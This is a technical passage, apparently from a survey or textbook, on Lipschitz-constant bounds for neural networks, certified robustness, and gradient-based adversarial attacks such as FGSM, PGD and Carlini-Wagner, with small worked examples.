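A large local Lipschitz constant does not show that adversarial examples exist either. Consider the score 2 + 100 · ReLU(x − 3). At x = 3 it is 2, and it rises with slope 100 to the right. Every ball around x = 3 therefore has a local constant of exactly 100, which certifies a radius of only 0.02. But the steep slope only raises the score, which is at least 2 everywhere, so x = 3 has no adversarial example at any distance.

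A score can also be steep in both directions. The score 2 + sin(1000x) has slopes as high as 1,000 and as low as −1,000 within any interval of length 0.01, but it always stays between 1 and 3, so it never reaches zero. The decision changes only if the score falls by at least the margin, and steepness alone does not show that it falls that far.

With several classes, steep scores can also be harmless because they rise and fall together. For example, two classes might have the scores 5 + 1000t and 2 + 1000t, where t is the input. The score vector has a Lipschitz constant of about 1,414, so the √2 formula certifies a radius of only 0.0015. But the first class leads by 3 for every t. The difference between the scores has a Lipschitz constant of zero, and using that constant instead would certify every radius.

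### A network whose constant really is large

These examples are artificial, but the constant can also become very large in a standard architecture. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that, for suitably chosen weights, the exact constant of a network with batch normalization grows at least exponentially with the number of layers. Batch normalization rescales each feature according to its size across a batch of inputs. The growth occurs even though the weight matrices preserve all lengths, so the linear steps amplify nothing.

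The proof compares two exponentially close inputs, each a matrix that represents a whole batch. The first matrix has linearly dependent columns, so it has less than full rank. The second barely has full rank. Repeated normalization gradually spreads out the columns of the second matrix, while those of the first remain dependent, so the two outputs end up a fixed distance apart.

When Soleymani and colleagues instead measured randomly chosen pairs of nearby inputs, the median and 95th percentile of the ratio of output change to input change stayed almost flat as the network became deeper. A network can therefore have an exponentially large Lipschitz constant even if its output changes only moderately between nearly all the pairs one would happen to test.

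They also recognize that the large constant might only make certificates pessimistic, without any label changing. To show that a label does change, they add a linear classifier whose boundary lies halfway between the two outputs. The first input's margin then does not shrink with depth, but an exponentially small change to that input moves its output across the boundary. The existence proof therefore needs both an explicit pair of inputs and a boundary between their outputs. If both outputs had been on the same side of the boundary, the constant of the normalized layers would have been just as large, but this pair would not have shown that adversarial examples exist.

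The theorem is about specially constructed networks that normalize with the current batch's statistics. Deployed networks normally use stored averages, which turn each normalization layer into a fixed linear step, so the proof does not carry over directly. There is some evidence from a ResNet56 trained on CIFAR-10 with batch normalization. Noise that added new directions to the image matrix reduced its accuracy much more than equally strong noise that changed only the strength of existing directions. A single Lipschitz constant does not show how the output change depends on the direction of the input change.

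### When the converse holds

For a linear classifier with two classes, the converse is true. Its score is w · x + b, its Lipschitz constant in the l2 norm is ‖w‖, and the boundary distance is exactly |w · x + b|/‖w‖. If this distance is smaller than the radius of interest, an adversarial example exists. Petersen and Zech give a formula for one, which moves x parallel to w, toward the boundary, by slightly more than this distance.

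The score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 equals 8 at the input (3, 1) and has Lipschitz constant 5, so the boundary is 8/5 = 1.6 away. Moving by 1.7 in the direction (−0.6, −0.8) leads to (1.98, −0.36), where the score is −0.5. This point is a witness, an adversarial example that proves one exists. The method works because a linear score has the same slope everywhere, so the score keeps falling at its maximum rate all the way to the boundary.

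Petersen and Zech also require the true class to stay the same, so a linear classifier has adversarial examples in their sense only under further conditions. Such an example exists whenever the input is closer to the classifier's boundary than to the true boundary. If the two boundaries meet at a large angle, one can exist even when the classifier's boundary is farther away, because a step toward it does not lead directly toward the true boundary.

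With several classes, the converse for linear classifiers needs a separate constant for each pair of classes, namely the norm of the difference between their weight rows. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) uses these constants to compute a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary for a 1-Lipschitz network followed by a linear layer. The bound is exact if the network before the linear layer outputs its input unchanged. Even then, the √2 formula can give a distance that is far too low. For example, if the scores are 4x and 3x, then at x = 2 the margin is 2 and the weight rows differ by 1, so the pairwise constant gives the correct distance of 2. The whole score vector has a Lipschitz constant of 5, so the √2 formula gives only 2/(5√2), or about 0.28.

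The converse also holds when the absolute value of the score equals the boundary distance everywhere, as it does for |x| − 1. Brau and colleagues use slopes to explain the connection between the score and the distance. The absolute value of a 1-Lipschitz score is never more than the boundary distance, and it is less if it grows too slowly away from the boundary. If a smooth score has a slope of exactly 1 throughout a region around the boundary, it equals the signed distance near the boundary.

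Farther from the boundary, a slope of 1 or −1 does not guarantee that the score equals the distance to it. The score |x − 3| + 1 has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at x = 3. At x = 5 the score is 3, but there is no boundary because the score never falls below 1. In principle, the signed distance to the boundary is a suitable score for any two-class classifier that has a boundary, but calculating it for an ordinary trained network requires finding the distance to the boundary, which is the original problem.

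### What an adversarial example proves about the constant

With several classes, as with two, a known adversarial example gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. If it lies at distance d from an input with margin m, then d cannot be smaller than the certified radius m/(√2 · L), and therefore

√2 · L ≥ m/d.

If the adversarial example has margin m′, the lower bound on L is higher, because the lead of the original class over the new one must change by at least m + m′. This gives √2 · L ≥ (m + m′)/d. The same inequalities hold for the local constant on the line segment between the two inputs, so they also show where the network is steep.

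For AlexNet, an adversarial example may prove only modest steepness. Szegedy and colleagues report an average distortion of 0.0065 for adversarial versions of 64 images. They define distortion as the root mean square change per pixel value, so in an image of 150,528 numbers it corresponds to an l2 distance of about 2.5. If one of these images had a margin of 10, and all the figures use the same pixel scale, an adversarial example at that distance would prove only that L is at least 2.8. The product bound is about 280,000 times as large.

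### Large bounds as an explanation

The 2013 paper describes the role of the bounds inconsistently. Szegedy and colleagues begin their stability analysis by writing that the network's instability "can be explained by inspecting the upper Lipschitz constant of each layer". They later write that, according to the table, instabilities can appear as early as the first convolutional layer, whose bound is 2.75. This is reasonable as a statement about the layer itself, because its linear step magnifies some input changes by that factor. But later layers may shrink or discard those changes, so the statement does not extend to the final scores. The mathematics instead supports the warning at the end of the same section that large bounds do not by themselves imply adversarial examples.

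Liang and Huang cite the 2013 paper and several later ones for what they call the common belief that convolutional networks with small Lipschitz constants are more robust. The belief is partly right, since lowering the constant while keeping the margins fixed enlarges the certified radius. But a large constant does not show that a network is fragile. Liang and Huang's title also overstates their theorems, which show only that large norms need not hurt robustness.

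Petersen and Zech more carefully write that large weights or gradients "facilitate" adversarial examples. This is exactly right for a linear classifier if the margin stays the same. For a ReLU network, they mean the gradient at the input itself, which can be small even when the Lipschitz constant is large.

If large layer norms explained adversarial examples, we would expect robust networks to have smaller norms. Liang and Huang tested this on four convolutional architectures trained on CIFAR-10. They applied several methods that reduce layer norms, then attacked the networks with a standard collection of attacks at an l-infinity radius of 1/255. A ResNet-18 without any of these methods classified 37.0% of the test images correctly under attack. The strongest setting of one norm penalty lowered this to 20.0%, while a moderate limit on singular values raised it to 43.2%. At a radius of 4/255,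 all of these networks misclassified almost every image.

They also measured the layer norms of networks trained on adversarial examples, which withstand attacks much better than ordinary networks. These norms were similar to or larger than those of ordinary networks, so layer norms are a poor guide to which of these networks are robust. The comparison does not rule out a role for steepness near the data, because it leaves out the margins, which may also differ, and because layer norms are not Lipschitz constants.

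To support the explanation that Brau and colleagues draw from the large bounds, one would have to show that the network's output changes sharply between the photograph and the decision boundary, and that this change favors another class over the correct one. The product bound shows neither. Adversarial examples like AlexNet's could occur even in a network whose Lipschitz constant is about 3.

### The undecided region

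A certificate and a known adversarial example together limit where the boundary can be. Suppose a search around x = 3 in the ten-block network finds the input 0.9, which is 2.1 away and has a negative score, so it is an adversarial example. The bound proves that there are no adversarial examples closer than about 0.002, and the input found proves that there is one within every radius of 2.1 or more. For radii in between, the two results leave open whether there is one, so the boundary could be anywhere from about 0.002 to 2.1 away. The true distance is 2, but it can't be determined from these results.

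The same reasoning applies to a whole test set. Fix a network, a norm and a radius. The true robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have no adversarial example within the radius. Certified accuracy counts only those for which a proof exists, so it cannot be higher. Attacked accuracy counts all the correctly classified inputs for which a particular attack failed. An input with no adversarial example survives every attack, so attacked accuracy cannot be lower than the true figure. Hence

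certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy.

Here is a made-up example with 1,000 test images.

| Result at the chosen radius | Images |
|---|---|
| Misclassified before any change | 100 |
| Correct, and the attack found an adversarial example | 380 |
| Correct, with neither a certificate nor an adversarial example | 170 |
| Correct and certified | 350 |

Of the 1,000 images, 350 are certified, so certified accuracy is 35%. The attack failed on those 350 and on 170 uncertified images, so attacked accuracy is 52%. The true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, because the 170 images are undecided. It would be 35% if all of them had adversarial examples and 52% if none did.

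Papers often use "robust accuracy" for more than one of these quantities. Liang and Huang define it in their theorems as the true share, but in their experiments they use attacks to measure it, so the 37.0% they report for the ResNet is an upper limit on its true robust accuracy.

The two sides of the inequality must refer to the same network, test images, norm and radius. If certified accuracy is then higher than attacked accuracy, there is a mistake. For example, Tobler and colleagues examined a faulty certifier. Their search brought attacked accuracy down to at most 13.2%, far below the certified figure.

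With correct methods, a tighter bound can move undecided inputs to the certified group, and a better attack can move them to the group with known adversarial examples. So the number left undecided depends on the bound and the attack as well as the network. The ten-block network and the original absolute-value network have the same true robust accuracy at every radius, but the product bound leaves many more inputs undecided for the ten-block network.

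## Where the looseness comes from and how far it can be removed

A product bound is exact only if every layer in turn amplifies the same change as much as it can. This rarely happens, because the change that one layer amplifies most usually comes out in a different direction from the one the next layer amplifies most. The bound is also loose because it allows for combinations of active ReLUs that no input produces.

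### Two causes in two small networks

The absolute-value network has a product bound of 2 and a true constant of 1. Its first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which stretches a change in x by a factor of √2. Its output layer adds the two hidden values, which stretches a change by another factor of √2 if both values rise equally.

When x rises from 3 to 3.1, the pair changes by (0.1, −0.1) before the ReLUs, which has length 0.141. The second unit is inactive for every positive x, so the change after the ReLUs is (0.1, 0), with length 0.1. This removes one factor of √2. The output layer adds the entries and gets 0.1. A change of the same length in the direction (1, 1) would have produced 0.141, so the misalignment removes the other factor of √2.

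No input makes both hidden units active. If one did, the two changes would cancel and the score would not move at all, because the directions (1, −1) and (1, 1) are perpendicular. A slightly different network shows what happens when they line up:

score = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1).

This threshold network outputs x − 1 when x is above 1, x + 1 when x is below −1, and 0 in between, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its output weights, 1 and −1, match the first layer's direction exactly, so the product bound of 2 equals the slope the network would have if both hidden units were active. But the first unit is active only above 1 and the second only below −1, so the bound is loose entirely because it includes the impossible case where both are active. Huster and colleagues identify the same problem in a 1-Lipschitz network whose two hidden units can never be active together.

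Choosing better weights would not always remove the looseness. For the l-infinity norm, Huster and colleagues prove that every ReLU network computing |x| has a product bound of at least 2. They add up how much a function's slope changes along a line, plus the absolute slopes at the two ends. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and each end contributes 1, so the total is 4. A network with product bound k has a total of at most 2k, so k must be at least 2. The slope of sin x never exceeds 1, but its total is infinite, and closer approximations need ever larger product bounds. Huster and colleagues extend the result to the l2 norm using the inequality ‖W‖₂ ≤ ‖W‖∞, which fails when W is a column of two ones, so their proof establishes the result only for l-infinity.

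Some looseness comes from using a larger constant than necessary for an activation function. The sigmoid, an S-shaped alternative to ReLU, is often given a factor of 1 in such products. Luo and colleagues show that its exact constant is 1/4. Using 1 still gives a valid bound, but over ten sigmoid layers it makes the product about a million times larger than using 1/4 would.

### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

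For a fixed set of active hidden units, a ReLU network is a linear function of its input. With one hidden layer, its slope is the matrix W₂DW₁, where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices and D is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each active unit and 0 for each inactive one. The Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of this matrix over all inputs where the slope exists. To find it, we need the pattern of active units that gives the largest norm, counting only patterns that some input produces. Twenty hidden units have about a million possible patterns, and a hundred have about 10³⁰.

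Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with a single hidden layer is at most a given number. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

The proof starts from the known NP-hard problem of maximizing Σ(hᵢ · σ)² for given vectors hᵢ, where every entry of σ lies between 0 and 1. Because the sum is convex in σ, its maximum occurs at a corner, where every entry is 0 or 1. Scaman and Virmaux build a network whose first weight matrix has the vectors hᵢ as columns and whose output row contains only ones. If σ is 1 for active units and 0 for the rest, the squared norm of the network's gradient equals this sum. They choose the vectors so that every pattern of active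 units occurs for some input. Anyone who could quickly compute the Lipschitz constant of such networks could therefore quickly solve the original problem.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not rule out exact answers for small networks or bounds much tighter than the product for large ones.

### Pairs of layers

Scaman and Virmaux propose SeqLip, a method that works through the hidden layers one at a time. For each layer, it takes the pair of weight matrices before and after the layer and looks for the on/off pattern that passes the largest change from the first matrix to the second. It then multiplies the results for all the layers. Each inner matrix belongs to two pairs, so SeqLip uses the square roots of its stretching factors in each.

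In a network with one hidden layer, SeqLip tests every activation pattern of the whole network. For the absolute-value network, one active unit gives a slope of 1 or −1 and two active units give 0, so SeqLip returns 1, the exact constant. For the threshold network it returns 2, because it does not check whether any input makes both units active.

The possible gain grows with depth. Suppose that each matrix strongly amplifies a single direction and that these directions are random. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so if all units were active, hardly any of the change would pass from one matrix to the next. But SeqLip is computed for the worst pattern, which keeps only the units where both directions have the same sign. Scaman and Virmaux show that the fraction this pattern lets through approaches 1/π, about 0.32. The bound then falls by a factor of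 π at every hidden layer, or by a factor of about 97 in a network with five linear layers. They describe this as the best improvement one can hope for. In a trained network, the directions are not random, and the matrices may amplify other directions almost as much.

Full SeqLip is a guaranteed upper bound, but testing every pattern is practical only up to about 20 units per layer. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux use gradient ascent to search for the worst pattern, and for very large matrices they keep only the 200 largest singular values. Either shortcut can underestimate the maximum, so the result is not guaranteed to be a Lipschitz bound. Where they could compute the true optimum, the gradient search came within 1% of it.

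### All layers at once

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids enumerating patterns. It uses only the fact that a ReLU's output changes in the same direction as its input and by no more. If the input of a unit changes by v and its output by u, then u lies between 0 and v, and therefore

u · (v − u) ≥ 0.

This is the slope constraint. LipSDP looks for a way to add up these inequalities, one for each unit, so that their sum limits the change in the network's output.

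The absolute-value network is small enough to do this by hand. Let the input change by Δ and the two hidden outputs by u₁ and u₂. The score changes by u₁ + u₂, and multiplying out shows that

Δ² − (u₁ + u₂)² = (Δ − u₁ + u₂)² + 2u₁(Δ − u₁) + 2u₂(−Δ − u₂).

The first term on the right is a square, and the slope constraints make the other two at least zero. The left side is therefore never negative, so the score changes by at most |Δ| and the Lipschitz constant is at most 1. For a chain of absolute-value blocks, adding up the same identity for each block again gives a bound of 1, even for the twenty-block chain with a product bound above a million.

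The multipliers here were 2 and 2, but in larger networks a computer has to find them. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) write the search as a semidefinite program, an optimization problem in which a matrix built from the unknowns must represent a quadratic expression that is never negative. The program maximizes a number F, and √(1/F) is then a guaranteed upper bound on the global l2 Lipschitz constant.

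LipSDP cannot tighten the bound for the threshold network. Its slope constraints allow u₁ = Δ and u₂ = −Δ, which would change the score by 2Δ. No real input change does this, because the biases keep the two units from being active together, but the constraints treat each unit separately and do not depend on the biases. LipSDP therefore returns 2, like SeqLip and the product bound.

One version of LipSDP uses a separate multiplier for every unit. Another uses a single multiplier for each layer, which takes less computation but gives a looser bound. The original theorem also allowed multipliers that link different units, but later work found counterexamples to it. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) restates the theorem with separate multipliers only, which avoids the counterexamples.

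LipSDP's main drawback is the time and memory it needs. Abdeen and colleagues say that the time for the semidefinite step of their own related method grows with the cube of the number of activations, so a network with twice as many units takes about eight times as long. Xu and Sivaranjani write that the computation LipSDP needs grows exponentially with depth. That is probably too strong, since standard algorithms solve semidefinite programs to a fixed accuracy in polynomial time, but LipSDP is still practical only for small networks. When Avant and Morgansen tried it on four image classifiers, it ran out of memory on all but the smallest, a seven-layer MNIST network. There it gave a bound of about 67,000, hardly better than SeqLip's 72,000.

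One way to save time is to give each layer its own program. Abdeen and colleagues derive such a split and show that the best value for each layer is the square of its largest singular value. Multiplying these values and taking the square root gives the product bound again, so a completely independent split loses the advantage LipSDP gets from treating the layers together.

ECLipsE, which Xu and Sivaranjani published in 2024, keeps the layers connected by working through the network in order, solving a small problem at each layer and passing the result on as a matrix. This works because, in LipSDP's large matrix, each layer's entries interact only with those of adjacent layers. The running time grows only linearly with depth. A faster version replaces the small problems with explicit formulas and gives a somewhat looser bound, but both versions guarantee an upper bound.

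### Bounds for one region

Restricting a Lipschitz bound to a small ball around one input removes much of the looseness, because many units cannot switch on or off within it. In the threshold network, the ball of radius 1 around x = 3 runs from 2 to 4. The first unit is active throughout the ball and the second is inactive, so the slope there is exactly 1.

Avant and Morgansen apply this idea one layer at a time. They calculate the largest value that each unit's input can reach within the ball. If that value is not positive, the unit stays off, and they delete it from the calculation. If a unit might switch on, they use a reduced factor. For example, a unit with an input of −1 at the original image and at most 1 elsewhere in the ball can raise its output by at most 1 while its input rises by 2, so its factor is 1/2. They then multiply the largest singular value of the reduced matrix by the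 radius of the ball to get the radius for the next layer.

A certificate requires choosing the ball before calculating the bound, and a larger ball gives a larger bound. Avant and Morgansen therefore increase the radius until the bound multiplied by the radius reaches the margin divided by √2. For one image on their MNIST network, this certified an l2 radius of 0.052, compared with 0.00051 from the global bound. For a CIFAR-10 network, the radii were 0.0042 and 0.00039. Calculating one bound took 0.1 seconds on the MNIST network, 16 seconds on AlexNet and 52 minutes on VGG-16, a larger image classifier. The method still multiplies the results for separate layers, so the bound remains loose when the directions they stretch most are misaligned.

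Bound propagation tracks the slope through the network. It first calculates an interval for every unit's input. If the interval is entirely positive, the ReLU's slope is 1; if it is entirely negative, 0; otherwise, the slope is between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic then combines these slopes with the weights to bound the slope of the whole network. The calculation is fast and gives a guaranteed bound, but it doesn't account for how the intervals depend on each other. For the threshold network on the interval from −5 to 5, both unit slopes are uncertain, so the bound is again 2.

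Cutting that interval at zero removes the looseness. The first unit is always off on the left half and the second is always off on the right half, so each half has a bound of 1. The whole interval then has the same bound, because any path across it consists of a part in each half. Branch-and-bound methods repeat such cuts automatically. They can make the bound as tight as time permits, but the number of pieces may grow very quickly in networks with many inputs.

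The 2025 version of ECLipsE combines local information with the semidefinite approach. At each layer, it uses the Lipschitz bounds already computed to find the range of every unit's input, then narrows the constraint on that unit's slope. For example, a ReLU that stays on has a slope of exactly 1, so the constraint no longer needs to allow every slope between 0 and 1. Xu and Sivaranjani report that the bound approaches the exact slope at the center of the region as the region shrinks. They also prove that the result is always an upper bound.

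LipMIP, by Jordan and Dimakis (2020), computes the exact local constant by solving a mixed-integer program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each ReLU has a variable that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, and linear inequalities tie it to the unit's input. In the threshold network, the first variable can be 1 only if x is at least 1, and the second only if x is at most −1. The program can never set both to 1, so it finds the true constant. The search may have to consider exponentially many combinations, which limits LipMIP to very small networks. Avant and Morgansen note that it also works only in the l1 and l-infinity norms.

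### Measured gaps

Researchers can measure how loose an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is by comparing it with a lower bound. The slope at any input is a lower bound, so they sample many inputs and keep the steepest slope. If that slope is close to the upper bound, both are close to the true constant. If they are far apart, the upper bound may be much too high, the sampled slope may be much too low, or both. CLEVER extrapolates from such samples to estimate a local constant, but it doesn't prove a bound.

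Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer to imitate a random smooth function. With only two inputs, they could approximate the true Lipschitz constant very closely by searching a fine grid. They also trained convolutional networks on MNIST, whose images have too many inputs for a grid search. Ordinary gradient search does not work either, because the slope of a ReLU network is constant within each linear piece. They instead used simulated annealing, a random search that occasionally accepts a less steep point to avoid getting stuck.

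| Network | Product bound | SeqLip | Steepest slope found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, 4 layers | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| Two inputs, 7 layers | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| Two inputs, 10 layers | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 174 | 86 | 25.5 |
| MNIST, 7 layers | 12,141 | 3,629 | 43.6 |
| MNIST, 10 layers | 4,500,000 | 820,000 | 107.8 |

In the ten-layer network with two inputs, the product bound is more than 1,100 times the steepest slope, and the SeqLip estimate is still 144 times too high. The grid search for the steepest slope is reliable, so nearly all of this gap is looseness. From four layers to ten, the product bound grew almost 600-fold, while the steepest slope less than tripled.

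The MNIST figures are less certain. The product bound for ten layers is about 42,000 times the steepest slope found, but the search may have missed much steeper places. On the ten-layer network with two inputs, simulated annealing found a slope of only 5.8, a third of what the grid search found. It could easily miss more in a space with 784 dimensions.

For AlexNet, Scaman and Virmaux obtained a product bound of 36.2 million and a SeqLip approximation of 5.45 million. They counted max pooling as a factor of 1, which is too low for AlexNet's overlapping windows, and left open whether their figures were close to the true constant or far above it. Szegedy and colleagues used different trained weights from Scaman and Virmaux, and their figures multiply to 793,000. Avant and Morgansen got 174 million when they ran SeqLip on AlexNet. A single number for AlexNet therefore means little without knowing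 the weights and how the calculation treated the pooling layers.

*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zou, Balan and Singh, 2019) provides better evidence. It reports a bound of 2,510 for the convolutional part of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, without the fully connected layers or contrast normalization. It also gives the exact slope at each of 500 ImageNet images, calculated by removing the matrix rows that the ReLUs or max pooling had switched off, multiplying the remaining matrices together and taking the largest singular value. The slopes ranged from about 0.2 to 1.6, so the bound was roughly 1,600 times the steepest slope in the sample.

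They also compared a million random pairs of images. The largest ratio of output change to input change was 0.0073, less than a hundredth of the steepest slopes. Two different photographs are far apart, and the line between them rarely follows a steep direction for long. Zou and colleagues found that the steepest direction varies considerably from image to image because each image activates different units.

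In the same experiment, removing the ReLUs raised the largest ratio over pairs from 0.0073 to 0.091 in AlexNet and from 0.048 to 1,100 in GoogleNet, a deeper network with parallel branches. GoogleNet's theoretical bound is about 9.7 trillion, so even without ReLUs the largest sampled ratio is billions of times smaller. Zou and colleagues attribute the gap to the same two causes as in the small networks. The direction that a layer amplifies most may not be among the signals that the previous layer can produce, and ReLU and max pooling tend to bring two signals closer together.

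They believe that the maximum over their 500 images is close to the true Lipschitz constant. They report that 50 photographs of one kind of fish had about the same range of slopes, while images of random noise had smaller and more uniform ones. This makes it unlikely that the network would be much steeper at another ordinary photograph. But it is weak evidence about images constructed to have steep slopes, which the global constant also has to cover. The batch-normalized networks of Soleymani and colleagues had an exponentially large constant that random pairs of inputs did not reveal.

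### Attention and transformers

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, raise a difficulty that does not arise with the earlier methods. They represent an input as a list of tokens, each a vector standing for a piece of text or a patch of an image. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. To compute the weights for one token, it takes the dot product of that token with every token and applies softmax, which exponentiates the dot products and divides each exponential by the sum of them all.

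Luo and colleagues show that the softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, where earlier work used 1. The attention layer as a whole still has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it also multiplies inputs together. The slope of a product, like that of x², grows without limit as the inputs grow.

Three tokens that are single numbers are enough to prove this. Let them be 0, t and −t, and leave out the weight matrices. The first token's dot products are all zero, so it gives each token the weight 1/3 and its output is 0. Now raise it from 0 to a small number h. Its products with the other two become ht and −ht, which shifts weight from −t to t. For small h, its output is approximately

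h · (1 + 2t²)/3.

The slope is 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10 and about 6,700 for t = 100. Since t can be as large as we like, no number bounds the slope for all inputs.

The Lipschitz constant is finite if the inputs are bounded. If no token exceeds B in absolute value, a similar calculation shows that the output of one token changes at a rate of at most 1 + 3B² when any single token changes. Pixel values have natural limits, and a language model's vocabulary contains only finitely many tokens, each with a fixed vector. So a transformer can have a finite Lipschitz constant on the inputs it receives, even though it has none over all possible vectors.

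Many transformers also rescale every token to a standard length before each attention layer, which keeps the attention inputs bounded. But dividing a very short vector by its length greatly magnifies small changes. Programmers normally add a small constant under the square root used to compute the length, to avoid dividing by zero. If this constant is 0.00001, the slope near zero is 1/√0.00001, or about 316. The product bound is finite again, but over twenty such layers the rescaling alone would contribute a factor of about 10⁵⁰, making the bound useless.

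Changing the attention formula removes the need to limit the size of the tokens. The layer can score two tokens by minus the square of the distance between them instead of by their product. A token is at distance 0 from itself, so it gives a token at distance d at most e^(−d²) times the weight it gives itself. A distant token can affect the average strongly only if its weight is large, but the weight falls much faster than the distance grows. For instance, d² · e^(−d²) never exceeds 0.37. When each token is a single number, every slope therefore stays below a bound that depends only on the number of tokens.

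It is still possible to certify a particular region with ordinary attention. For example, the tokens could be 0, 1 and −1, with the first allowed to move by up to 0.1. Its dot product with itself lies between 0 and 0.01, and its dot products with the other two tokens lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Interval arithmetic turns these ranges into limits on the softmax weights and shows that the first token's output never exceeds 0.104. The true maximum is just under 0.100. If a classifier's score were 0.2 minus this output, its sign could not change anywhere in the region. This small example doesn't show how well the method scales, because the intervals widen at every layer of a deep transformer.

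For full-sized language models, sampled slopes are much easier to obtain than useful upper bounds. In *Fitting Is Not Enough*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how fast the prediction loss of LLaMA-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, changes when an input token's vector changes. The slope was below 0.02 for nearly all tokens but much larger for a few. As they added tokens, the maximum slope mostly leveled off, with occasional jumps when one of the rare steep tokens appeared.

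Xu and colleagues treat the sampled maximum as a reasonably accurate estimate of the Lipschitz constant, citing Khromov and Singh, who studied mainly image networks. The jumps are a reason for caution, since a maximum that depends on a handful of tokens may rise again with the next sample. The sampled slopes are also only lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant, so they cannot certify robustness. They measure the effect of tiny changes to a token's vector, whereas editing text replaces one vector with another some distance away.

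Xu and colleagues rounded the model's weights to three bits each, which saves memory. The slopes rose noticeably, but the loss hardly changed.

### What the exact constant would leave open

Better algorithms can enlarge certified radii considerably. Suppose the ten-layer network with two inputs had a score of 3 at some input and an exact Lipschitz constant of 17.1. The certified radius would be 3/17.1, about 0.18, compared with 0.0012 from SeqLip and 0.00016 from the product bound. But even the exact constant would not show that an adversarial example exists.

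In experiments on AlexNet, Zou and colleagues moved an image in the direction of steepest slope and divided the change in output by the length of the step. For very small steps, this ratio matched the calculated slope. For larger steps it fell, because different units became active along the way. So even if we know the exact slope at an image and its direction, we cannot assume that the output will keep changing at that rate until the network's decision changes.

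## Searching for adversarial examples: what success and failure prove

An attack is a program that searches the ball around an input for an adversarial example. A single success proves that one exists, and anyone can check it by measuring the distance between the two inputs and running the network on both. The check does not depend on how the attack found the second input, so the attack can use approximations and guesses.

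The distance to the example is also an upper limit on the boundary distance, and a better attack may lower it.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient of some quantity, usually the cross-entropy loss. The gradient lists the slope of that quantity with respect to each pixel, and backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes it in one backward pass. Softmax turns the network's scores into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, so raising the loss lowers that probability.

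In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the shortest change r that moves an image into a chosen wrong class while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. This problem is too hard to solve exactly, so they minimized

c · ‖r‖ + loss(x + r, chosen class)

with L-BFGS, a standard optimization method that estimates curvature from successive gradients. The first term favors short changes, and the second favors inputs that the network puts in the chosen class. They repeated the search with different values of c. A heavier weight on length gives a shorter change until the search no longer reaches the chosen class, so the best c is the largest one that still succeeds. (The paper asks for the smallest, apparently by mistake.)

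This method would find the shortest change if the loss were convex, but a network's loss is not, so the change it finds may be longer than necessary. Even so, the average distortion on AlexNet is 0.0065, less than two brightness steps of 1/255.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced this slow search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

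x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x).

The attack moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. If the score is linear, this shifts it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the largest shift any change of l-infinity norm ε can produce. With 784 weights of average absolute value 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the score shifts by 0.78, although each pixel moves by only 0.01.

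The method treats a network as linear throughout the ball, which often works well enough. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a radius at which people can still read the digits, a linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered test images and a deeper network misclassified 89.4%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead of one large one. After each step of size α, it moves any point that has left the ball back to the nearest point inside:

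x_(k+1) = Proj(x_k + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x_k)).

PGD searches for the largest loss within a fixed radius ε of the original input, usually starting from a random point in that ball. For the l-infinity norm, the attack uses the signs of the gradient, and the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. For l2, the attack divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs.

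The absolute-value network shows why several steps can help. With x = 1.5 and a radius of 3, the fast gradient sign method moves the full distance to −1.5, skipping the interval where the score is negative. The score at −1.5 is 0.5, so the class is unchanged. PGD with steps of 0.2 goes from 1.5 to 1.3, 1.1 and 0.9, where the score is −0.1 and the class changes.

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD arguably the most widely used and powerful attack of its kind. It also reports that Madry and colleagues, who popularized the method, argued that PGD can find the worst change within the radius. It is reasonable to hope this holds for many networks, but no theorem guarantees it for all of them.

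Carlini and Wagner's attack from 2017 goes back to looking for the shortest change. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write its objective as

maximize L(x′) − λ · ‖x′ − x‖,

with a binary search over λ to find the shortest change that succeeds. For L, Carlini and Wagner proposed the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. With scores of 5, 2 and 1 and the first class correct, L is −3. It becomes positive exactly when the network prefers a wrong class, so it measures progress toward the decision boundary directly.

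The choice of attack can greatly change the upper limit on the boundary distance. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, ran two attacks on the same CIFAR-10 network. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average l2 change of 0.195. An iterated version of the fast gradient sign method needed 0.721, because it changes many pixels by equal amounts, which increases the l2 norm. In the l-infinity norm, the iterated method needed a smaller change than Carlini and Wagner's attack, 0.018 against 0.023.

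### AutoAttack

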